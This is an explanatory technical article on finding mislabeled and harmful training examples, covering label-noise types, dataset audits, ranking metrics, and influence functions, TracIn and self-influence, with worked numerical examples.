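# Finding mislabeled and harmful training data with influence functions and related signals

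## Bad training examples and how a detection signal is scored

Training-data debugging means finding the examples in a machine-learning dataset that make a model worse. A classifier, for example, learns from inputs paired with labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "truck", and training adjusts it until it can produce the label from the photograph. Some labels are wrong, some inputs are damaged or don't belong in the dataset, and some examples are accurate but still teach the model something its developers do not want. Checking every example by hand is slow. Seven student volunteers spent about two years going through 400,000 scanned pages for Larson and Leach's *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026).

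Most developers can check only a small part of their data. So they train a model on the data as it stands, compute a number, called the signal, for every training example, and sort the examples from most to least suspect. A reviewer starts at the top of the list and removes, corrects or keeps each example until time runs out. The signal only has to put the examples in a useful order. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires its "trust score" only to rank labels by how probable they are, which is easier than estimating the probabilities.

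### Basic terms

For each input, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits for a photograph are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. The loss here is 0.41 if the label is "cat" and 2.41 if somebody typed "horse" by mistake.

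Training lowers the loss by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called its parameters. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite the gradient. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes the loss's curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so methods that need the Hessian have to approximate it.

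A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. A validation set consists of examples that developers hold back from training and use to evaluate the model. Its labels often come from the same annotators as the training labels, and may be wrong too.

### Wrong labels

A mislabeled example is one whose recorded label differs from the correct one. This definition is clear when each input has exactly one correct label. But if 99% of the cases that look like a given input belong to one class and 1% to another, it is unclear whether an example with the rarer label is mislabeled. George and colleagues use the convention that a label is wrong when its true probability given the input falls below a chosen threshold. Nobody knows that probability in practice, and they concede that the convention is poorly suited to uses where under-represented cases matter most. Telling errors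 from rare but correct examples is a hard problem in its own right.

Researchers call label errors "noise" and classify them by what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform, or symmetric, label noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and an error rate ε, the recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, and each wrong class has probability ε/(K − 1). For example, with ten classes and an 18% error rate, each wrong class has a probability of 2%.

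People confuse some classes more often than others. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers to each image. The workers mixed up trucks and automobiles roughly 25–30% of the time, far more than other pairs. A transition matrix describes this class-dependent (asymmetric) noise. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets the label j. Models built to tolerate noise can cope with uniform errors, but class-dependent errors in 20% of labels can cut test accuracy by up to about 20%, according to earlier work that Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) cite in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*.

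A transition matrix still gives every truck the same chance of being mislabeled. Under feature-dependent noise, which much of the literature calls instance-dependent, the chance of an error depends on the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces such errors by degrading images and collecting the labels that a pool of classifiers gives them. As the contrast of a dog photograph drops, the fur and snout disappear and the silhouette starts to look like a black cat. Speckle thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the open top closes and it looks like a 9. Automatic labeling rules also make errors that depend on the input. A rule that marks every message containing the word "free" as spam will mislabel legitimate messages that contain the word but get most others right. Wei and colleagues tested statistically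 whether the workers' errors varied with image features, and concluded that human errors also depend on the input.

For other inputs, no label in the set is right. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) calls this open-set noise, which is the usual name. A reviewer can only remove such an example or add a class for it.

### Inputs that do not belong, and accurate examples that do harm

Some examples are bad because of their inputs. Myrtakis and colleagues distinguish outliers, corrupted by a fault such as a broken sensor or a bad scan, from clusters of examples that come from a different source. To imitate such clusters, they added pictures of clothing to a training set of handwritten digits.

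RVL-CDIP, the collection that Larson and Leach audited, has a natural case. It is a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, and its pages come from the archives of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The phrase "image not available" appears in the text of 494 pages, 375 of them labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for every one of the 54 placeholder pages in the test set, including the 11 with other labels.

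The same collection shows how a correctly labeled example can do harm. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on about 92% of the pages, and the codes vary with the company and batch a document came from. A classifier that received only features of the codes sorted pages into the 16 types with 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. A state-of-the-art model lost 11 points when the auditors erased the codes. A letter with such a stamp helps teach the model to read stamps, even though its label may well be correct.

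Whether that counts as harm depends on what the developer wants. The benchmark's test pages have the same stamps, so a team that cares only about the test score has no reason to do anything about the stamps, but a team that wants to sort a hospital's paperwork does. Similarly, a transcript in which a chatbot flatters the user may faithfully record what a human writer produced, and there is no correct label to compare it with. It is harmful only if the developer wants a chatbot that does not flatter. Calling an example mislabeled therefore requires a correct label to compare it with, while calling it harmful requires a goal, which somebody has to state as something measurable. Mislabeled examples are also not always harmful. When Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) added wrong labels to training data for the benchmark *AQuA*, some of the models got better.

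### How common label errors are

A 2021 study estimated an average error rate of 3.3% across ten well-known datasets. This was the usual figure for some years, and Goswami and colleagues quote it as a minimum. Recent audits have found much higher rates. Larson and Leach checked every page in RVL-CDIP, so their figure has no sampling error, and found that 10.5% were mislabeled: 5.2% fit none of the 16 document types, 3.8% belong to a different type from the recorded one, and 1.5% belong to two or more. Their earlier estimate, based on a sample, was slightly too low.

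The average error rate depends on the auditors' label definitions, which they had to write themselves because the original release had none. Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Error rates also vary widely by category, from 1.5% of labels among résumés to 31% among letters. Of the letters that the auditors could relabel, 84% were memos, and the boundary between the two categories is unclear even under the new criteria.

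Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled all 50,000 validation images in the ImageNet image benchmark and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the thousand classes. They make no claim about the training set, but one label in ten is a fair working figure for a large benchmark that nobody has cleaned.

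Error rates are higher for harder labeling tasks. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items checked in two datasets that translate English into formal logic, though the samples were small (275 and 100 items). In training data for coding agents, automated tests serve as the labels, because they decide whether the agent's solution counts as correct. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) judged that 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that could reject a correct solution, often because the tests required behavior that the task description didn't mention. Language models made some of these judgments, so the exact share is uncertain. Human labels for one pool of tasks support the general pattern, with 61% of the tasks that the agent never solved labeled as flawed in this way, compared with 21% of those it sometimes solved. After the researchers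 added one missing sentence to a task description, the agent's successes rose from zero to seven in eight attempts.

### Scoring a ranking

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are mislabeled, and a reviewer checks the 200 most suspect examples and finds 80 errors. Precision, the share of checked examples that are bad, is 80/200, or 40%. Recall, the share of all bad examples that the reviewer found, is 80/100, or 80%. Checking 200 examples at random would have found about 20 errors. For someone who can check only a fixed number of examples, the most useful summary is probably that checking 20% of the data found 80% of the errors.

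| Measure | Definition | In this example | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of checked examples that are bad | 40% | 10% |
| Recall | Share of bad examples found | 80% | 20% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random bad example ranks as more suspect than a random good one | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | Precision at the rank of each bad example, averaged | 0.21 to 0.89 | 0.10 |

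The first three measures depend on where the reviewer stops. AUROC and AUPRC (the areas under the receiver operating characteristic and precision-recall curves) cover the whole ranking, so they can't be calculated from the example, which doesn't give the order within the top 200 or below it. Both would be higher if the 80 errors came first in the list than if they came after the 120 good examples.

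When errors are rare, AUROC can be high even if most flagged examples are good. Suppose the dataset grows from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, still with 100 errors, and the signal separates good from bad as well as before. The threshold that catches 80 errors now also flags 1,320 good examples, so precision falls from 40% to under 6%. AUROC stays the same, but AUPRC falls. The chance level for AUPRC also drops, from 0.10 to 0.01, so AUPRC is hard to interpret without the error rate.

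F1 depends on a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can make a method look better than it is. Myrtakis and colleagues set theirs using the number of errors they had inserted, which a developer with real data would not know. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores finding the wrong labels separately from estimating how many there are. It uses the fact that the share of examples a method flags equals the error rate times recall divided by precision. The flagged share therefore matches the error rate only when precision and recall are equal. In the example above, it is 10% × 0.8/0.4 = 20%, twice the true rate.

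Averaged versions of F1 need more care. Goswami and colleagues report an F1 weighted by the size of each class. If the classes are the good and the bad labels, a method that flags nothing scores 0.85 in the example, because 900 of the 1,000 labels are fine. Flagging nothing would average about 76 out of 100 across their error rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. One of the four methods they tested scored between 75.2 and 76.0 under uniform noise on 14 of 16 datasets, so it may have detected very few of the bad labels in those datasets.

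### Why experiments inject errors

All of these measures require knowing which examples are bad. Experts can check the examples a method flags, but Goswami and colleagues point out that this measures only precision, because the experts never see the errors the method missed. Measuring recall requires knowing whether every label is correct. *Generating the Ground Truth* (2023) lists three ways to get this information: use a dataset whose labels people have already corrected, simulate clean data and add errors, or add errors to a real dataset. Most studies add errors to a real dataset, which is easy, works at any size, and lets the experimenter choose the error rate.

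Scoring a signal on labels that the experimenter deliberately changed is flawed because the real dataset already had errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are already wrong and the experimenter changes 100 others. A perfect signal would place all 150 at the top of the list, but the answer key contains only the 100, so the signal's measured precision over those 150 is 67%. Nobody can tell how large this effect is without checking all the labels. Some studies also change more than half of the labels, up to 80%, which Goswami and colleagues call unrealistic.

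The larger doubt is whether injected errors resemble real ones. Random label flips are the easiest to program, but they are scattered, so a wrong label usually conflicts with everything else the model has learned, whereas real errors often agree with one another. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) therefore tests on labels from imperfect labeling rules, whose mistakes cluster where the rules fit the data poorly. Wei and colleagues' version of CIFAR-10, in which three workers relabeled each image, provides human errors alongside the original labels. The error rate ranges from 9%, when the workers' vote decides the label, to 40%, when the experimenter picks a wrong label wherever a worker gave one. Injected errors can also hide differences between methods. In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), eight cleaning methods performed about equally well on them.

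Randomly flipping labels doesn't test whether a method can find mistakes that annotators made consistently. If a third of the "letters" in an archive are really memos or something else, a model trained on those labels learns that memos are letters and confidently predicts the wrong label. Larson and Leach ran confident learning, a common method that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on their test pages, where the correct labels were already known from the hand check. Depending on the model, it found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels.

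## What influence measures and how it is estimated

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it. Leave-one-out influence is the loss on another example after this retraining minus the loss before. A positive value means the training example helps, because the loss is higher without it, and a negative value means it does harm. A developer can also use another measure of behavior, such as a logit, instead of the loss.

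The idea comes from statistics. In the 1970s Cook studied how much a linear regression changes when an analyst deletes one observation, and Hampel's work on robust statistics described how an estimate responds to a tiny change in one observation's weight. These effects matter because a single outlier can move a least-squares line arbitrarily far. Their datasets were small, and one that Cook and Weisberg used in 1980 had 24 observations.

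Retraining is too slow for most modern datasets, since n training examples require n + 1 models. Even that many isn't enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary randomly from run to run, so two models trained on identical data differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that halving the error in one example's estimated influence takes about four times as many models. They also describe a method by Feldman and Zhang that needs fewer models, though still thousands. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and compared the models that had seen an image with those that had not.

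### The influence function

The influence function estimates leave-one-out influence from one trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks. The derivation slightly changes a training example's weight instead of removing the example entirely.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R. Now give z a little extra weight ε, and minimize

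R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The minimum depends on ε, so call it θ̂(ε). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term becomes the Hessian H of R times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second becomes the gradient of the loss on z:

H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has weight 1/n in R, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, and the parameters move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, the product of this movement and the gradient for another example, z′, gives the change in the loss on z′:

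influence of z on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Koh and Liang's version omits the 1/n and has a minus sign in front, so in their paper a positive value marks a harmful example.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. In directions where the loss has little curvature, the parameters can move far without raising the loss on other examples much, so an example that pushes them in such a direction has a large influence. When Koh and Liang left this term out for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7. With the term included, many of the harmful images were also 7s, ones that the model treated as very different from the test image.

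Accurate records can also have negative influence. In another experiment, Koh and Liang used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deliberately removed 20 children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these predictions, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned had strongly negative influence, and the fourth had strongly positive influence. All the labels were correct, but ranking patients by influence made it easy to find the group with missing data.

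### An example with five labels

Consider a model that is a single number θ, fitted to the labels 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 with half the squared error, ½(θ − y)², as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 0.2, so the loss on each clean example (one with the label 0) is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Without the label 1, the best fit and the loss on each clean example are both 0. The leave-one-out influence of the label 1 on each clean example is therefore exactly 0 − 0.02 = −0.02.

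The influence function uses the gradient θ − y, which is 0.2 for a clean example and −0.8 for the odd one. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The estimate is ⅕ × 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.032, which has the right sign, but its magnitude is 60% too large.

The formula makes two errors that partly cancel. It treats the loss on the clean example as a straight line with slope 0.2, but the loss flattens out as θ approaches 0. Multiplying that slope by the true parameter change of −0.2 would give −0.04, twice the right answer. The formula also underestimates the size of the parameter change, giving −0.16, because it uses the curvature of all five examples when only four remain.

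Both errors shrink when each example has less effect on the fit. With 20 ones among 100 labels, the fit is still 0.2, but removing a single 1 changes the loss on a clean example by −0.00158, close to the influence function's estimate of −0.0016. For debugging, the ranking of examples by influence matters more than the exact values, and the formula ranks them correctly even with five labels. There, the influence of one clean example on another is 0.011, and the formula gives 0.008. Both values are positive, so the odd label is the only one with negative influence on the clean examples.

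### Avoiding the full Hessian

Inverting the Hessian of a network with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by computing H⁻¹ ∇L(z′, θ̂) directly for each z′ of interest. This requires only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Scoring each training example then takes only a dot product between its gradient and the stored result.

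*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews two common ways to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, which is the hard part of computing influence. LiSSA refines an estimate over hundreds or thousands of steps, each using a random batch of data. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices, which take much less compute to invert. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is more accurate for large models, but their error bound assumes that its directions of curvature are exact and that only the amount of curvature along each direction is wrong.

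### TracIn

TracIn follows the loss through training instead of asking what would happen at a new minimum. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single step. If step t uses the training example z and has step size η, it changes the parameters from θₜ to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ).

For a small step, the change in the loss on z′ is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters. The loss on z′ therefore falls by

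L(z′, θₜ) − L(z′, θₜ₊₁) ≈ η ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step on z also reduces the loss on z′. The influence of z on z′ is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used z. With batches of b examples, each example's gradient product with z′ is divided by b. On a small digit classifier, the correlation between these predictions and the actual loss changes was 0.978.

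Nobody wants to store the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ), for i = 1 to k.

Here θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the step size around it. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints affects how accurate the estimate is. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the step-by-step ones than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

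TracIn with only the final checkpoint is the influence function without the inverse Hessian, up to a constant. With many checkpoints, it estimates how much each training example reduced the loss on z′ during training. The exact reductions, added up over all training examples, equal the total fall in that loss. Leave-one-out influence instead concerns a different training run, one without z.

Leave-one-out influence and TracIn treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains two copies of a mislabeled photograph, removing one may change almost nothing because the other remains, so both have little leave-one-out influence. TracIn still counts the effect of the training steps taken on each copy. Leave-one-out influence probably also understates the effect of errors that annotators repeat, since the model can learn the same error from similar examples.

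But TracIn doesn't predict what removing an example would do. Suppose gradient descent on all five labels in the earlier example continues at 0.2 with a step size of 0.1. The model no longer moves, but each step adds ⅕ × 0.1 × 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.0032 to the odd label's score. After 100 steps the score has changed by −0.32, sixteen times the true leave-one-out influence. (The four clean labels gain 0.0008 each per step, so the total stays the same.) The sum ignores that leaving the odd label out of one step would change where every later step starts. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) derives the missing term, which multiplies the Hessian at each step by the parameter change so far. In the five-label example, adding this term makes the estimated parameter change settle at the influence function's value.

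Unrolled differentiation includes this term. It differentiates the final parameters with respect to an example's weight through every step of the training run, which tends to be more accurate than the influence function but requires more computation.

| Estimate | What it needs | What it assumes | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | n + 1 models, or several times as many to average out randomness | Nothing about the model | Leave-one-out influence |
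| Influence function | The final model and its curvature | A converged model and an invertible Hessian | Leave-one-out influence near the final model |
| TracIn | Checkpoints from one run | Small training steps | An example's share of the loss reduction in that run |
| Unrolled differentiation | Every step of one run | A small change in the example's weight | The effect of lowering that weight throughout the run |

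### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss is convex with a single minimum, that training has reached that minimum, and that the Hessian there is invertible. Regularized logistic regression meets all three conditions, but deep networks usually meet none.

The influence formula can be correct even when the loss is not convex. Schioppa and colleagues proved that if the Hessian is invertible and the gradient is zero, the slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula correctly describes how that point moves. They could not guarantee that retraining would reach that point, because a network has many minima.

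A model has not converged if developers stop training it early, which they often do to save money or avoid overfitting. If someone then removes an example and continues training, most of the change in the model may come from the extra training rather than the removal.

The Hessian H of a large network has near-zero curvature in most directions and negative curvature in some. In Schioppa and colleagues' image classifier, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularization meant to keep the problem stable was around 0.0001. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature for the usual losses. Adding a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, known as damping, then makes the matrix invertible. Practitioners often have to choose λ without any true influence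 values to compare against.

Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual loss changes on a small convolutional network that had not converged. But the test was rather favorable, because they looked at only the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the existing parameters instead of from scratch. Basu, Pope and Feizi later found that influence functions often failed to predict the results of retraining deep networks, and called them fragile.

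### A different target

Poor agreement with retraining could mean that the influence calculation is inaccurate, or that it accurately estimates something else. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the target from its approximation a major lesson of recent work. Much of the credit for this belongs to Bae, Ng and colleagues, who split the disagreement into five parts in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

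Three of the five parts of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining come from differences in the target. The influence function describes a change near the current parameters, whereas retraining usually starts from scratch. Damping penalizes movement away from those parameters. The formula also leaves out the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are errors from treating a curved response as a straight line and from approximating the inverse Hessian. Across classifiers, regression models, image reconstruction and a small language model, the differences in target accounted for most of the disagreement.

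Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that practical influence functions come close to, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

(average departure from the current predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the current parameters).

For cross-entropy, the first term is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the recorded labels. The model unlearns z slightly and otherwise stays as it is. The idea was tested by removing randomly chosen examples from a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and comparing the estimated changes in test loss with changes measured in three ways. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

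| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence function was not useful for predicting the results of retraining from scratch, but it ranked examples by the new quantity fairly well. Bae and colleagues removed only about 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough.

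Bae and colleagues also tested whether the proximal Bregman response helps find bad labels. They gave random labels to 10% of the training examples in the same MNIST subset, trained a network with two hidden layers, and ranked the examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. Ranking by the proximal Bregman response found over 80% of the mislabeled examples in the first 20% of the data, and the influence function did about as well. A random order would have found 20%. The signal evidently doesn't have to predict retraining to be useful for this task. But random labels on clean digits are about the easiest errors to find, and a random order is the weakest baseline.

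### Influence that fades

Schioppa and colleagues raised a deeper objection, that a formula based on a small change no longer applies after enough training steps. Even if two runs use the same data in the same order with the same random choices, slightly changing one example's weight in one run makes the two models' parameters differ slightly, and that difference can grow exponentially as training continues.

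They tested this on BERT, a language model, classifying the sentiment of sentences, and on a ResNet classifying CIFAR-10 images. They lowered the weight of one training example at a time, continued training from a saved checkpoint, and checked how well influence scores predicted the changes in test loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and fell steadily. They concluded that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of further training, not of retraining in general.

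That limit suggests a way to correct a wrong prediction, which is to find the 50 training examples that most support it, give them the label the prediction should have had, and train for at most 50 more steps. In tests, this worked much better than relabeling random examples for BERT, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2%.

### Influence across many training runs

Someone cleaning a dataset usually cares more about whether an example tends to harm the models that training produces than about its effect on one particular run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes over training runs. One version measures the change in average loss, and others measure changes in how much the runs vary.

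They also derived the influence function in this setting without assuming convexity. They proved that if step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, training settles into a local minimum, and some further technical conditions hold, the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions that the formula can't determine. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions had little effect. So a developer can approximately sample the models that training without z would have produced by taking models from several ordinary runs and shifting each one's parameters by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

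On this account, the near-zero correlations with retraining are largely due to noise. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very slightly, while individual runs vary a lot. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over many random seeds, the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples were clearly correlated, although they made those predictions with unrolled differentiation, which takes more compute than the influence function.

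The noise affects the scores as well as the retraining. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and a related method, TRAK, give inconsistent scores when only the shuffling of the data changes. An example that looks harmful in one run may look harmless in the next, so it is risky to act on a ranking from a single model. On CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the 5,000 images whose removal was predicted to reduce validation loss the most, using either one model's influence scores or the average over ten models. Both approaches improved test accuracy over training on all the data, and averaging improved it more.

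## Self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss

To compute the influence of a training example z, a developer has to choose an example z′ on which to measure the loss. A developer with no verified labels may have no good choice, because a helpful training example looks harmful if the label of z′ is wrong. Self-influence avoids this problem by using z itself as z′. It is the loss on z after retraining without z, minus the current loss on z. A high value means the model would do much worse on z if it had not trained on it.

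Setting z′ = z in the two formulas from the previous section gives

influence function: (1/n) ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

TracIn: Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖²

TracIn and the influence function both measure self-influence as a kind of squared length of the example's gradient. TracIn uses the ordinary length, while the influence function gives extra weight to directions in which the loss has little curvature.

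Neither score can be negative if the loss curves upward in every direction, but the loss of a large network doesn't always do so. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an image classifier with 300 million parameters. Training ended at a point where the loss curved downward in some directions, and they computed self-influence using only the directions where it curved upward.

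### The five labels again

In the five-label example, the fit is 0.2 and H is 1. The odd label has a gradient of −0.8, so its self-influence is ⅕ × 0.8² = 0.128. Each clean label scores ⅕ × 0.2² = 0.008.

Retraining gives higher values than the formula. Without the odd label, the fit drops to 0 and the loss on that label rises from 0.32 to 0.5, so its exact self-influence is 0.18. The exact value for a clean label is 0.01125. The formula is 29% too low for both, so it still scores the odd label 16 times as high as a clean one and preserves the ranking, which is all a reviewer needs.

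TracIn gives the same ratio of 16 at the final fit, where the squared gradients are 0.64 and 0.04. An earlier checkpoint can be less useful. If training passed through θ = 0.5, all five labels had a squared gradient of 0.25 there, and adding this checkpoint to the final one cuts the ratio to about 3. In large networks, early checkpoints are often more useful than later ones, because the gradients of memorized labels shrink later in training.

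### Why wrong labels should score high

Garima and colleagues expect a mislabeled example to have a strong positive influence on itself, because it is an outlier and training on it lowers the loss for the wrong label. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has fitted the wrong label, at least partly.
2. Few other examples support that label, so without this one the model would predict something else.
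3. The estimate is high where removing the example would raise its loss a lot.
4. Wrong labels therefore come near the top of the ranking.

Most correctly labeled examples have many similar examples that support their labels, so removing one changes little. In experiments, the conclusion has often held even when one of the premises did not, but it has failed in at least one important case, errors made by real annotators.

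### Early tests on injected errors

Koh and Liang tried self-influence on spam filtering in 2017. They took 4,147 emails from the Enron collection, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. For this model, self-influence works out as

(1/n) (1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the probability that the model gives the recorded label and x is the vector of word features. The factor (1 − p)² grows as the model disagrees with the label, as the loss does, and xᵀH⁻¹x is large when the words are unusual for the dataset. Koh and Liang simulated a reviewer who worked down the ranking and corrected every flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, this reviewer found the errors sooner than one who started with the highest losses or checked emails at random. Unusual wording evidently added something to the loss here.

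In 2020, Garima and colleagues tested errors that were harder to spot. They trained a model on the original CIFAR-10 labels, then relabeled 10% of the images with the wrong class that this model scored highest, so each new label was the most plausible mistake. TracIn placed more than 80% of the errors in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and representer points, a method that writes a model's logits as a weighted sum over training examples, each placed fewer than 50% there.

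All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. But TracIn used checkpoints from throughout training, whereas the influence function used only the final model. Scores from the epoch 30 checkpoint (an epoch is one pass through the training data) put more mislabeled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while scores from epoch 150 put more mislabeled trucks there, probably because the network learns some classes earlier than others.

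### A fitted label can be harder to find

By the end of training, Garima and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a training accuracy of 99.6% on data with 10% wrong labels, so it must have fitted at least 96% of the wrong labels. This satisfies the first premise of the argument but is a problem for the third.

The five-label model can't show this because its one parameter can't fit all five labels exactly. Suppose we add a second parameter, φ, to its prediction for the odd example only, much as a large network can use some quirk of a photograph to memorize its label. Setting θ = 0 and φ = 1 now fits all five labels exactly. If φ started at 0, training without the odd label would leave it there, and the loss on that label would be 0.5 instead of 0. The exact self-influence of the odd label has risen from 0.18 to 0.5. But every gradient is now zero, so the influence function gives all five labels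 a score of zero, and so does TracIn if it uses only the final checkpoint. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) describes the general problem that influence functions assign no influence to an example the model fits without error.

A small penalty on φ restores the ranking. With ½ × 0.01 × φ² added to the average loss, the model predicts 0.95 for the odd label, and the influence function gives that label a score of 0.002. This is far below the exact value of 0.499, but about 60 times the score of a clean label.

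Schioppa and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a real network. They randomly relabeled 20% of the examples in a small sample of MNIST and trained a network with 800,000 parameters for 10 epochs, for 100, and for 100 with a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization). They compared LiSSA and TracIn with their own method, named Arnoldi after the algorithm it uses. Their method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian to find the directions in which the loss curves most, and ignores all the others. After about six minutes of preparation, it scored the data in 2 seconds, while LiSSA took 4,900 seconds. The table gives the AUROC of each self-influence ranking.

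| Estimate | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 100 epochs with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.989 | 0.766 | 0.966 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.923 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint | 0.987 | 0.631 | 0.993 |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 0.997 | 0.923 | 0.997 |

After 10 epochs, every method separated the wrong labels from the correct ones almost perfectly. Training for 100 epochs without the penalty let the network overfit, and the methods that use only its final state did much worse. TracIn with ten checkpoints declined less, presumably because some of the checkpoints came from before the network had memorized the wrong labels. With only the final checkpoint of a heavily trained model, as is usual with published models, results are likely to be closer to the middle column.

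Self-influence can find wrong labels even when the model hasn't fitted them. In Garima and colleagues' own MNIST test, again with 10% of the labels wrong, the network reached a training accuracy of 89.9%. It had probably learned nearly all the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones, yet TracIn again found errors faster than the two other methods tested.

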